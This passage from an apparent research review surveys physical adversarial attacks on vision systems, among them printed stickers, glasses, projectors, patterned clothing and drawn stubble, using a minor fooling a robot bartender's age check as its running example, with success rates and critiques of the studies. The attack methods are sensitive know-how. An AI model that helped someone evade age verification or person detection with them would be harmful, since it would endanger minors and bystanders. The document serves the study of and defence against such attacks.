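|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards least likely category | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The classifier was right on 71 to 80% of photographs of the unaltered prints, so even the weakest attack on paper had a real effect. But the order of the three attacks reversed between image files and paper. The attack that was almost perfect on files did worst on paper because it relied on fine detail that the printer and camera destroyed.

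Selecting the pictures carefully didn't help the least-likely-category attack either. In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures whose altered files the classifier got wrong with high confidence. Accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1% with the single-step attack but was 87.5% with the least-likely-category attack, higher than for random pictures. C should therefore not rely much on a perfect result on his laptop. A tester who only alters image files may misjudge which attack is dangerous, since the one that looks worst on screen may be harmless at the bar while a cruder one succeeds.

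Researchers disagreed about the effect of distance. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For a repeated-step attack on a detector, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that such signs pose little danger to a car, because it takes many images as it approaches a sign and will classify most of them correctly.

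The evidence does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so it is poorly suited to measuring attacks. A single-step attack on a separate sign classifier worked better from further away, where its destruction rate (the share of adversarial images that stopped fooling the classifier) was 22%, compared with 70% close up. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's coarser pattern. So each pattern has a distance at which it works best. A car's distance from a sign changes constantly, but a customer at a bar stands about a metre from the camera and waits, which makes the attack easier.

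### Averaging over many views

Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) soon answered the question with a method called expectation over transformation.

The idea is to put the distortions into the calculation. Let $t$ be one possible combination of angle, distance, lighting and noise, and let $T$ be the range of combinations that the attacker expects, with their probabilities. Instead of the score of one image, he maximises the average score over all of them, minus a penalty for visible change:

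$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[g\big(t(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same distortion, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives that difference. Athalye and colleagues worked with categories, so they used the log-probability of the chosen wrong category in place of the age $g$. The program cannot compute the average over infinitely many conditions, so at each step it draws a few dozen at random, averages their gradients, and adjusts the image accordingly.

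In an invented example, pattern P adds 12 years to C's age estimate when he faces the camera, 1 year when he turns left and 2 when he turns right, an average of 5. Pattern Q adds 10, 9 and 9.5 years in the same three views, an average of 9.5. An attack computed for the frontal view alone would produce P, which gets him a drink only if he keeps facing the camera. Averaging over the three views would produce Q, which works in all of them.

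Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 pictures, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, lighting and noise. On average the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer 96.4% of the time. They then included the rendering of a three-dimensional object in $t$ and computed surface colours meant to work from any side. In simulation these colours succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, but far less often on some objects.

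The final test used two objects made by a colour 3D printer, each photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in only 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10. It classified the same objects correctly when they had their normal colours. The attack worked even though the printer's colours were noticeably off, because the calculation had allowed for random colour errors.

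A wider range of conditions requires a larger and more visible perturbation, and no solution exists if the range is too wide or the limit on the perturbation is too tight. The method also guarantees nothing outside the range that the attacker assumed. C would have to guess the height of the camera, the colour of the lamps and the way the software crops his face, although he can learn most of this by ordering a drink. The experiments covered two objects and one classifier, whose internals the attackers knew completely. The turtle showed that robust physical examples exist, but it is little evidence of how often one would succeed against a product on sale in 2026.

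### Stickers on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues set out to alter an existing object, a full-sized stop sign, rather than print a new one like the turtle. They also averaged over conditions, but used real photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as simulated distortions, arguing that a simulation can miss subtle physical effects. A mask confined the perturbation to a few areas that looked like graffiti, and an extra penalty discouraged colours that a printer can't reproduce.

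They tested the result in two stages. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. With black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier labelled it as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs, the 100% reported in the abstract. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone on the car, and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second classifier, the success rates were 80% in the laboratory and 87.5% on the road. A different sticker design on the same sign worked in only two thirds of the laboratory photographs.

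An image counted as a success only if the classifier had been right about the unaltered sign from the same position. The flip rate uses the same logic, and a test of a robot should too. Otherwise, errors that distance or glare would have caused anyway would be counted as successful attacks.

An attack's success also depends on how the robot combines several frames. For their drive-by test, Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would take a majority vote. Suppose a pattern gets C past the threshold in one frame out of five, and the robot takes ten frames. If it pours as soon as any frame reaches 25, he succeeds 89% of the time. If it requires six of the ten, he succeeds 0.6% of the time. These figures assume that the frames are independent. Frames from the same second are not, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, a robot that takes new frames until it gets a usable estimate should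 not keep taking them because the estimate is low.

Critics soon objected to how the experiment's images were cropped. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two common detectors on the same images and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as normal ones. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and its boxes are never exactly right, whereas a classifier receives an image that already consists mostly of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every image by hand, which, according to their critics, removed most of the effects of distance and angle that the attack was said to overcome.

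Eykholt and colleagues partly concede the critics' point in the published version of the road-sign paper. When they cropped the images semi-randomly, the targeted success rates fell to 70% and 60% for the two classifiers. The sign still got some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, and any wrong label is dangerous for a stop sign. They also report that an improved version of their method later misled one of the two detectors. The critics had used the word "currently" in their title and had never claimed that such an attack was impossible.

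For service robots, the objection applies to some tasks more than others. A delivery robot uses a detector to find pedestrians in a street scene, so the road-sign result is weak evidence about it. (The next section covers experiments on detecting people and attacks that people wear.) An age estimator is much more like the road-sign classifier. Lu and colleagues wrote that no application needs to classify closely cropped road signs, but the robot bartender classifies a closely cropped face every time someone orders. Straightening and scaling the crop also removes some of the tilt and distance that would otherwise spoil C's pattern. The main protection left is that the crop is imprecise, and the results with semi-random crops suggest that this makes the attack less effective but doesn't stop it.

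### A sticker on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, altered the camera itself, whereas all the attacks above alter the thing in front of it. They printed small dots on transparent film and put the film over the lens. Each dot appears in the image as a faint blurred spot, which anyone who notices it will probably take for dust.

A dot so close to the lens is always out of focus, so the attacker can't produce the fine patterns that work on image files. Li and colleagues therefore printed and photographed real dots, fitted a mathematical description to them, and searched for the best positions and colours among those they knew they could make. Because the sticker stays in place while the scene changes, they optimised one arrangement for many photographs of the same kind of object.

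The attackers tested their dotted stickers on five 1,000-frame videos. One sticker was meant to make the classifier label a keyboard as a computer mouse, and another to make it label a street sign as a guitar pick. On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong answer in 52% of the frames and the right one in 27%. (The 49.6% in their abstract comes from a simulation with more dots.) Some of the errors may not be due to the dots, because the same classifier recognised only 85% of keyboards and 64% of street signs in unaltered test photographs, and the videos include odd angles. The attackers also knew the classifier's internals, and the 1,000 frames of a single video are far from independent trials.

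The sticker on the lens overlays every image the camera captures, so it affects every customer until someone removes it, whereas a perturbation on C's cheek affects only C. The sticker therefore suits the third party in the threat table, who wants the robot to refuse other people.

Li and colleagues computed each sticker for a single class of object and did not test people, so it remains unclear whether one sticker would lower everybody's estimated age. Faces are all one kind of object, and the camera at a bar sees them at similar sizes, which should help the attacker. But the same few dots would have to lower the estimates of both 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble may not need a computed sticker, because a smear of grease that hides every face from the detector also sends every customer to the document check. An operator can look for both stickers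 and grease by regularly comparing a picture of the empty bar with one taken on the day of installation.

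## Evidence from attacks on face recognition and person detection

The physical attacks described so far altered the camera lens or objects such as signs, a turtle and a keyboard. Researchers have also put computed patterns on people. None of the experiments below tests an age estimator, so they are only indirect evidence of whether customer C could get his drink. They are more relevant to a robot that opens a guest's account by face recognition, or one that must detect people to serve them or steer around them.

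### Why impersonation is harder than avoiding recognition

A face recogniser turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embedding of a stored photograph. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Let $F(x')$ be the embedding of a guest's altered face, $s$ his own stored embedding, $t$ that of another guest, and $\tau$ the threshold for a match. He avoids recognition if

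$$\cos\big(F(x'),s\big)<\tau,$$

and he impersonates the other guest if

$$\cos\big(F(x'),t\big)\ge\tau.$$

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) uses the common names for these goals, dodging for the untargeted attack and impersonation for the targeted one.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and the guest's unaltered face is 40 degrees from his stored photograph and 90 degrees from the other guest's. He can dodge by moving 20 degrees directly away from his photograph, or about 50 degrees in almost any other direction. To impersonate the other guest, he has to move at least 30 degrees towards one particular face. A random move doesn't help, because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions and nearly all directions leave him about 90 degrees from his target.

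Dodging and impersonation also harm different people. When a registered guest dodges recognition, the robot treats him as a stranger and he loses access to his own account. When he impersonates another guest, the robot opens that guest's account and that guest pays. Customer C's problem probably falls between the two, since he needs to look older but not like any particular adult.

### Glasses, hats and masks

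Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed computed patterns on paper and stuck them to the front of ordinary eyeglass frames. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid face recognition, treats this as the founding physical attack on the technology. Three members of the team wore the glasses and were photographed a few dozen times per attempt in a room without outside windows. The team attacked two networks it had trained itself, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, so it knew both completely.

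Dodging worked in at least 80% of the photographs for every wearer and both networks. Impersonation was much less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of the photographs, including one in which a man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two succeeded in only about 16%. Six attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the wearer and target matter a great deal.

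*AdvHat* (2019) describes an adversarial pattern on a paper sticker worn on the front of a hat. Komkov and Petiushko computed the pattern for ArcFace, a public face recogniser, allowing for the way paper bends around a forehead, and tested it on ten people. The sticker made the wearers match their own reference photographs less closely, which is called dodging. It leaves the face uncovered, so a robot that asks customers to remove their glasses would still see the sticker.

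Later designs are harder for staff to notice. *Face De-Identification* describes patterned face masks and medical bandages for dodging and impersonation. An operator can't reasonably ask a patient to take off a bandage.

According to the same survey, flat accessories tend to work less well against commercial systems, partly because those systems also check for fakes. Researchers have therefore computed patterned 3D surfaces that an attacker can print and wear on the face. In physical tests described in the survey, these surfaces got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. These tests are more relevant to a hotel robot than the tests with glasses, because the attackers did not build the systems they attacked.

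### Phones, projectors and reflections

Recent attacks use light instead of printed paper. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the pattern on a phone that the wearer held near their mouth. A user uploads a portrait, and within an hour the software returns patterns that reduce the face's similarity to the unaltered portrait, as measured by three public recognition networks. The researchers targeted a commercial face-recognition camera without knowing its model, so the attack relied on patterns made for the public networks also working on the camera.

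Three women and two men took part. An attack counted as a success if the camera identified the volunteer as someone else. The two versions of the new pattern succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, while three older designs, also shown on the phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%. The camera still recognized the volunteers when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, so the attacks did not work simply by hiding the mouth.

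The protocol describes 25 trials per volunteer for each method, or 125 in all. But every published rate is a multiple of 4%, which would fit 25 trials in total. If there were only 25, the 56% rate would represent 14 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 76%. The two new versions would differ by two successes. The better version used smoothing, which the paper argues is less necessary on a phone screen.

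The camera still detected a face when the attack succeeded, and with higher confidence than with the older designs. The robot would therefore treat the guest as somebody new instead of asking him to face the camera. A guest who has reached his drinks limit could exploit this if the robot lets him register again without checking whether his identity document already belongs to an account. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test impersonation, so their result doesn't show that someone could use a phone to open another guest's account.

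A projector can change how the whole face looks without covering it. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) tested the feasibility of this with 50 subjects, using a webcam and a projector against two open-source recognisers and a commercial one. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) computed a face-like pattern of light for impersonation, modelling how the projected light mixes with daylight on skin and how the camera processes the image. They argue that the attack can also get past liveness detection, which tries to tell a living face from a picture or mask, because nothing covers the face, and that the attacker can switch to another target by loading another pattern.

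The projected pattern has to line up with the wearer's eyebrows, eye and nose. The *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) reports 50 physical tests in which misalignment caused no real difficulty. Those tests show that an attacker can aim the projector, but they don't measure how often a camera accepts him as someone else. The light model also uses measurements of Asian skin and the spectrum of sunlight, so its colours may be off for people with other skin tones or under bar lighting.

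*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a theatre illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image towards the audience. The reflection appears between the attacker and the camera, so another person's features overlap the attacker's. The researchers built the set-up from consumer electronics. They report high success against five open-source face recognisers and say the attack also evaded software that looks for blended faces or presentation attacks.

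Both set-ups need equipment in front of the camera. A customer with a projector or a sheet of glass would attract attention at a busy bar, but perhaps not at an unattended robot in a hotel lobby late at night. Allowing the robot to open accounts only while staff are nearby removes much of that opportunity.

### Hiding a person from a detector

A person detector draws a box around each person and gives the box a confidence score. The robot ignores boxes below some threshold, often 0.5. To hide someone, an attacker has to push the score of every box around that person below the threshold. This attack is untargeted, meaning that the detector doesn't have to mistake the person for anything in particular. Untargeted attacks were less harmful than targeted ones in face recognition, but in person detection they produce the dangerous error, in which a waiting customer gets no service or a delivery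 robot fails to stop.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a square patch for this purpose, printed it on cardboard, and had a person hold it in front of his body. They knew the detector, an early version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. While computing the patch, they varied its angle, size and brightness, a simple form of the averaging over views used to produce the turtle. Their evidence for the printed patch was a video demonstration. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, say that researchers usually assess such patches in the real world only to a limited extent and without measurements.

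In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger pattern more thoroughly. The pattern covers about 85% of the body, so it is closer to a full set of printed clothes than to a sticker. They computed it for YOLO-v5n, a small detector, and then used an ordinary surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, to film people in the clothes. They recorded five videos in each setting, but the paper does not state how many people wore the clothes.

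The table shows how often the detector still found the person. A detection counted only if its confidence was above 0.5 and its box overlapped the person's true position well enough. AdvTexture and AdvReal are earlier patterned garments, and members of the same team made AdvReal.

| Movement | Plain clothes | AdvSerial | AdvTexture | AdvReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 8.7% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
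| Turning around | 100% | 17.6% | 21.7% | 23.4% |
| Swinging the arms | 100% | 29.3% | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| Walking | 100% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Running | 100% | 15.8% | 48.9% | 41.8% |
| Sneaking | 100% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 12.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the higher detection rates for walking and arm-swinging to the limbs, which cover parts of the pattern and give the detector an unaltered human shape to find. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the detector found runners less than half as often as walkers. The comparison with the older garments may also favor the new one, because the team computed its own design for this detector but generally used the older designs as their inventors had released them.

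Customers at a bar usually stand, so a robot that offers a drink when it detects a person would ignore someone in these clothes most of the time, which is annoying but harmless. The same miss is much worse in a delivery robot if the person is standing in its path and the robot relies only on its camera to find people.

#### From missed frames to a missed person

A robot sees many frames a second and may need to find a person in only one of them. If the frames were independent, a detector that finds a walking person in 35.6% of frames would find him at least once in ten frames with probability

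$$1-(1-0.356)^{10}\approx 99\%.$$

For a standing person the figure would be about 60%. The attack is less weak than this figure suggests, because the frames are not independent. Huang and colleagues designed the pattern to produce long runs of misses by penalising a detection more heavily the longer the run it interrupts.

In their simulation of a road junction with an older version of YOLO, the longest run of misses in a video was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29. At 25 frames a second, the camera's speed in the physical tests, those runs last 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel 0.7 and 1.7 metres in those times. Whether that is dangerous depends on how far ahead the robot normally detects people and how quickly it can brake.

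Many robots also use a tracker, which follows a person from frame to frame. In simulation, the failure rates of two trackers that depend on the detector's boxes rose from 8% to 57% and from 8% to 89%. The failure rate of a third tracker, which looks for an image region resembling the person it has been following, rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. But that kind of tracker needs the person's starting position, so it helps most when someone puts on the pattern after the robot has found them.

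#### When the attacker has the wrong detector

Most of these results assume that the attacker has access to the target detector. Huang and colleagues also used simulation to test patterns computed for YOLO-v2 on three detectors released between 2023 and 2025. With the patch by Thys and colleagues, these newer detectors still found 92% to 97% of the people. With AdvSerial, the newest detector found 92% and the other two found 64% and 67%.

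The results for Faster R-CNN, which differs in design from the YOLO detectors, are hard to reconcile. In one comparison, AdvSerial had a 79% success rate against it after training on YOLO-v2, but in another, transfer from the YOLO detectors to Faster R-CNN was only 4% to 30%. A buyer shouldn't rely on either result.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller patch that transfers better to other detectors. The method, TriPatch, lowers the detector's confidence, moves its boxes off the person, and interferes with the step that removes duplicate boxes. In digital tests on two collections of photographs, the patches cut average precision, a combined measure of missed people and false alarms, to below 45% for every pairing of the detector used to train the patch with the detector attacked. Each detector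 scores 100% on the unaltered images because the researchers treated its output on those images as correct.

Yan and colleagues also report that YOLOv8's average precision was 16% against the older patch by Thys and colleagues, whereas Huang and colleagues found that YOLOv8 still detected people wearing that patch 92% of the time. The two measures differ, and so do the images, since one team pasted patches onto photographs and the other rendered clothed figures seen from above. Yan and colleagues probably also computed the patch afresh for each detector. If so, the method works well against a model that the attacker has but poorly against one that he doesn't, and a supplier's claim that a robot "resists known patches" means little unless the tester computed the patches for that robot.

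In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three orientations (facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side). The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and most consistently when the wearer faced the camera. They call its success at 30 degrees "acceptable". They do not name the detector used in this test or give the number of volunteers, so their claim that the system "completely fails" is difficult to assess.

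The distances are still informative because people stand at those distances from a service robot. In the outdoor test by Huang and colleagues, which covered 5 to 30 metres, Faster R-CNN and another detector remained more reliable at close range. But the results of Yan and colleagues suggest that being close to the customer doesn't always protect a robot, even though a customer a metre away fills much of the image and the patch covers only part of him.

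Delivery robots also move, while most of the cameras in these tests were fixed. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) filmed one person in a printed shirt and trousers from a drone, with changing distance and viewpoint. They had computed the pattern for a detector they knew, using many simulated viewpoints and sizes. In simulation, the pattern hid the person in 93% of images, but in only 59% when they left out the variation in size. An attacker can therefore prepare for camera movement, although a drone films people from above and a pavement robot films them from below.

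### The robot arm that closed on a hand

All the detection experiments above measure only the detector's output. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) let a robot act on that output. They used a UR10e, an industrial arm built to work close to people, in a demonstration where a visitor holds out a card and the arm takes it.

A visitor waves to start the arm, a camera above the gripper films the card, and a detector locates the card's centre. The arm follows the card. If the centre stays in the same place for two seconds, the gripper closes there.

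The researchers stuck a printed patch to the card. They had computed the patch from 50 photographs to lower the detector's score for the card and raise its score for the hand holding it. Because they knew the detector and the arm's rules for using its output, they could make the detector report the false position with enough confidence and steadiness to pass the two-second test. The detector had learned only one category, cards, so the arm treated anything it detected as something to grip.

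In 20 trials of the targeted patch, the gripper struck the hand in five, or 25%. In the other 15, it reached for somewhere other than the card. With so few trials, the true rate of hand strikes could be from about 9% to 49%. The paper's wording indicates that the hand was a real person's. The arm's built-in safety functions, including limits on speed and force, allowed the team to run tests with people involved.

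The relevant figure for the danger to hands is the 25% success rate, for an attacker who knew everything about the system. The paper also reports success rates of 90% for 20 trials of an untargeted patch and 57.5% for both patches together, but these are poor estimates of that danger. The untargeted patch was not aimed at the hand, and in the digital tests the researchers counted any shift in the card's position as a success, even half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide.

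A robot bartender's arm also moves towards things that people hold, such as a glass or a payment card. The experiment shows that an error in the camera software can pass through the rest of the control program and cause a movement towards a person. Jia and colleagues suggest a filter that detects hands, which would help in this case. But the filter would be a second classifier that an attacker could also try to mislead, so the limits on force remain important.

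### How far the results apply to service robots

These experiments show that attacks on face recognition and person detection can work in the physical world. They are much weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed against a particular robot, mainly because of who took part and what the attackers knew.

The number of people is small almost everywhere. Three wore the glasses, five held the phone, and one walked under the drone. A success rate from five volunteers describes those five, and it could be quite different for people with other skin tones, builds or hairstyles. The same problem affects video. Suppose that ten videos contain 100 frames each, and that the results of frames in the same video have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 frames then carry about as much information as

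$$\frac{1000}{1+(100-1)\times 0.5}\approx 20$$

independent ones. These numbers are invented, but a detection rate with two decimal places, taken from ten videos, is certainly less precise than it looks.

Sharif and colleagues, Huang and colleagues in their physical tests, and Jia and colleagues all had the model they attacked, which mostly makes their attacks look stronger than an ordinary customer's would be. The best evidence here about an attacker without the model is the phone experiment, which roughly halved recognition in a laboratory with cooperative volunteers. However, a robot's maker can't rely on keeping the model secret, because many robots run freely available detectors, and a patch that works on one unit will probably work on every unit with the same software.

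Other differences favour the attacker. At a bar, an attacker can stand still in front of the camera and return the next day with a different pattern.

None of these experiments attacked a service robot working among the public. The closest was Jia and colleagues' experiment, which used an industrial arm in a demonstration that the researchers controlled. The papers also describe no case in which a customer or passer-by used an optimised pattern against a service robot, so they provide no basis for estimating how common such attacks are.

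The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that they don't happen, since a successful one is as easy to overlook as an ordinary false pass. A simpler explanation, at least for bars, is that a seventeen-year-old who wants a drink can borrow an identity card or ask an older friend to order, either of which is far less work than computing an adversarial pattern.

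## Makeup, drawn beards and unusual appearance

A minor may not need to compute an attack to look older to a camera. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used software to draw stubble on photographs of children, without optimising it against any model. On average, about a fifth of the children whom age estimators had correctly put below 13 were then classified as 13 or older.

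### Shortcut learning

Such errors come from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that was correlated with the right answer in its training data and was easier to learn than what its developers intended. Sarridis and colleagues give the example of CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which blond hair is strongly correlated with being female. A model trained on these photographs to tell women from men ends up using hair colour.

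Facial hair is a more awkward case, because it really does depend on age. Suppose that a training collection contains 1,000 children and 1,000 adults, and that 2 of the children and 300 of the adults have visible stubble. Of the 302 people with stubble, more than 99% are adults, so a model that treats stubble as strong evidence of adulthood has learned something true. Now suppose that equally many minors and adults visit a robot bar and that another 100 of the minors draw stubble on their chins. Only 75% of the people with stubble are now adults, but the model gives stubble the same weight as before. (The numbers are invented.)

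Drawn stubble is still an adversarial example, since a human bartender would see a boy with pencil on his chin. Customer C can draw it without a gradient, a substitute model or a colour printer. He only has to guess which features raise the estimator's age estimate, and he will probably guess well, because he associates the same features with adults.

### Four drawings and seven models

Sarridis and colleagues tested seven publicly available models. FairFace, MiVOLO and ViT-Age are ordinary image models trained to estimate age. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 learn from images paired with text, and their developers had tuned them to sort faces into age groups. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are general models that answer written questions about an image, and the researchers asked them for the person's age as a number.

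The faces came from three public collections: UTKFace, Adience and FairFace. The age threshold was 13, the minimum age on services such as Instagram and Facebook. For each underage face, a program located the eyes, mouth and chin and drew beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick in the right place. This gave five versions of each face that differed only in the drawing.

The averages below are over all 21 combinations of a model and a collection.

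| Drawing | Average flip rate | Average change in estimated age | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard stubble | 20.8% | +2.9 years | 61.4% (MiVOLO) |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | +1.6 years | 39.5% (SigLIP2) |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | −0.2 years | 22.4% (MiVOLO) |
| Moustache | 2.5% | +0.1 years | 8.4% (ViT-Age) |

MiVOLO accounts for much of the effect of stubble. Without MiVOLO, the average flip rate would be about 15%. Stubble affected LLaVA-1.6 the least, flipping 7.3% of its correct decisions on UTKFace and under 1.5% on the other two collections. Sarridis and colleagues don't know why, and mention its training data and architecture as possible reasons.

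Accuracy on unaltered faces poorly predicted these results. LLaVA-1.6, ViT-Age and FairFace had nearly the same average error, between 3.2 and 3.4 years, but stubble flipped 3% of LLaVA-1.6's correct decisions, 23% of ViT-Age's and 19% of FairFace's, averaged over the three collections. A buyer therefore can't tell from a product's average error alone whether stubble would flip few or many of its correct decisions.

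The drawn moustache had surprisingly little effect, partly because it made some models guess lower ages. MiVOLO judged the children in UTKFace to be 0.4 years younger on average with a moustache, and its share of correct underage decisions rose from 80.4% to 86.7%. Across all the models, the moustache flipped 2.5% of the correct decisions but also corrected some earlier errors, so accuracy hardly changed. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed those flips. The average also matters little to an attacker, who can switch to drawn stubble if the moustache makes him look younger.

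The crudeness of the drawing may also have mattered. When Sarridis and colleagues used an image generator to add the alterations more realistically, the flip rate rose from 2.5% to 15.7% for moustaches and from 20.8% to 36.3% for beards, but fell slightly for lipstick. The generator repaints part of the face, so it may also have aged the skin slightly.

The researchers in this study altered stored photographs and put no makeup on children, so the results don't show how eyebrow pencil would look on camera in a dim bar. They say that tests on real, physically altered faces are still needed. They also tested the face estimate alone, whereas an online platform can combine it with other signals, such as account activity. That limitation matters less at a robot bar, which usually has no information about a new customer except its camera images. The Adience results also have a small flaw, because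 one of the "underage" groups covers ages 8 to 13 and so includes some children who were old enough to pass.

For a bar, the biggest difficulty in applying these results is the age difference between a nine-year-old and a seventeen-year-old. If stubble added the average 2.9 years to customer C's estimate of 16, he would pass a threshold of 18 but not one of 25. MiVOLO's average shifts of 6.8 to 8.6 years would take customer B, whom the robot puts at 20, past 25 and leave C just short of it. But these shifts come from young children, on whom a beard is very strange. Some seventeen-year-olds already have stubble, so drawing more of it may add fewer years.

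### Which children pass more often

On the FairFace photographs, drawn stubble flipped 24.0% of correct decisions about Indian children and 23.7% about Black children, averaged over the models. The rate was 19.2% for Middle Eastern children, 17.9% for Latino children, 17.7% for White children, 15.2% for Southeast Asian children and 13.9% for East Asian children. Girls had higher rates than boys for all four drawings. The relative difference was largest for eye makeup, at 4.8% for girls and 2.4% for boys, and almost zero for the moustache, at 2.0% and 1.9%.

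Sarridis and colleagues describe the rates for Indian, Black and Middle Eastern children as consistently higher than those for other groups. This holds for stubble and eye makeup, but lipstick flipped more decisions about White children (10.4%) than about Indian children (10.1%). Sarridis and colleagues give no margins of error for the groups, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

One group can have a higher flip rate because the estimator already judges its members to be older, or because the beard adds more years to estimates that started out equal. Suppose that an estimator puts unaltered ten-year-olds from one group at 11 and those from another at 9. A beard that adds three years to both estimates raises them to 14 and 12, and only the first group passes. The beard had the same effect on both groups, so the unfairness comes from the ordinary estimates. The published flip rates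 don't distinguish between the two causes, although a supplier would have to fix them differently. In either case, an age check that a drawn beard defeats more easily for Indian girls than for East Asian boys protects those girls less.

### Retraining the final classifier

Sarridis and colleagues also tried a repair that needs little training. They left each network unchanged and trained a small new classifier on the features it computes, much as iCub learns new objects. The training photographs included some with the drawn alterations. In the smallest case, the number of altered photographs was 1% of the number of underage photographs.

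Such a small group has little influence in ordinary training. The method that worked best, BPA, sorts the training images into clusters with similar features and adjusts the weight of each cluster so that a rare kind of image can still influence the result. The table gives the share of underage faces in the FairFace collection that each model still classified correctly with whichever of the four drawings lowered its accuracy most.

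| Model | Original model | Ordinary retraining, 1% altered | BPA, 1% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 88.4% | 84.7% | 95.6% |
| MiVOLO | 29.8% | 59.2% | 93.0% |
| ViT-Age | 73.0% | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 61.6% | 87.2% | 93.2% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 64.6% | 78.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.9% | 85.8% | 94.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 97.5% | 89.2% | 95.4% |

BPA helped six of the seven models, and MiVOLO by far the most. With BPA, stubble flipped 3.7% of MiVOLO's correct decisions, compared with about 34% after ordinary retraining. LLaVA-1.6 did better without any retraining. Ordinary retraining made three of the models worse, so retraining a model on fake beards does not guarantee an improvement. Using more altered images generally helped, but MiVOLO with BPA reached 96.9% with 5% altered images and only 92.3% with 10%, where the results varied a lot between repetitions.

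Such a small change apparently succeeded because the features of a child with a drawn beard still contain enough information about the child's real age for a better classifier to use. In the iCub study, the features were already wrong when they reached the final classifier, but the attacker there, unlike someone who draws a beard, had searched for changes that moved the features as far as possible. An attacker who computes a pattern against the retrained model could still succeed, and Sarridis and colleagues did not test this.

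The retrained classifiers were tested only on underage faces, which is a more serious problem for a bar. A classifier that called everybody underage would score 100% on that test. The altered training images were also all of children, so the new classifiers may have learned to treat this kind of lipstick as a sign of a child, which would be a second shortcut in the opposite direction. A 30-year-old woman in red lipstick would then find it harder to get a drink than before. The tests can't rule this out, so a supplier who offers such a repair should also show how often the repaired model classifies adults with makeup or beards as underage.

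### Moustaches outside the laboratory

Children have tried the same thing on real age checks. In *The Online Safety Act*, a report by the British non-profit Internet Matters, a mother says she caught her twelve-year-old son drawing a moustache with an eyebrow pencil. The check estimated his age as 15. According to Fortune (2026), the report noted several cases in which the trick worked. These are families' accounts, and they don't show how many other boys drew a moustache and failed.

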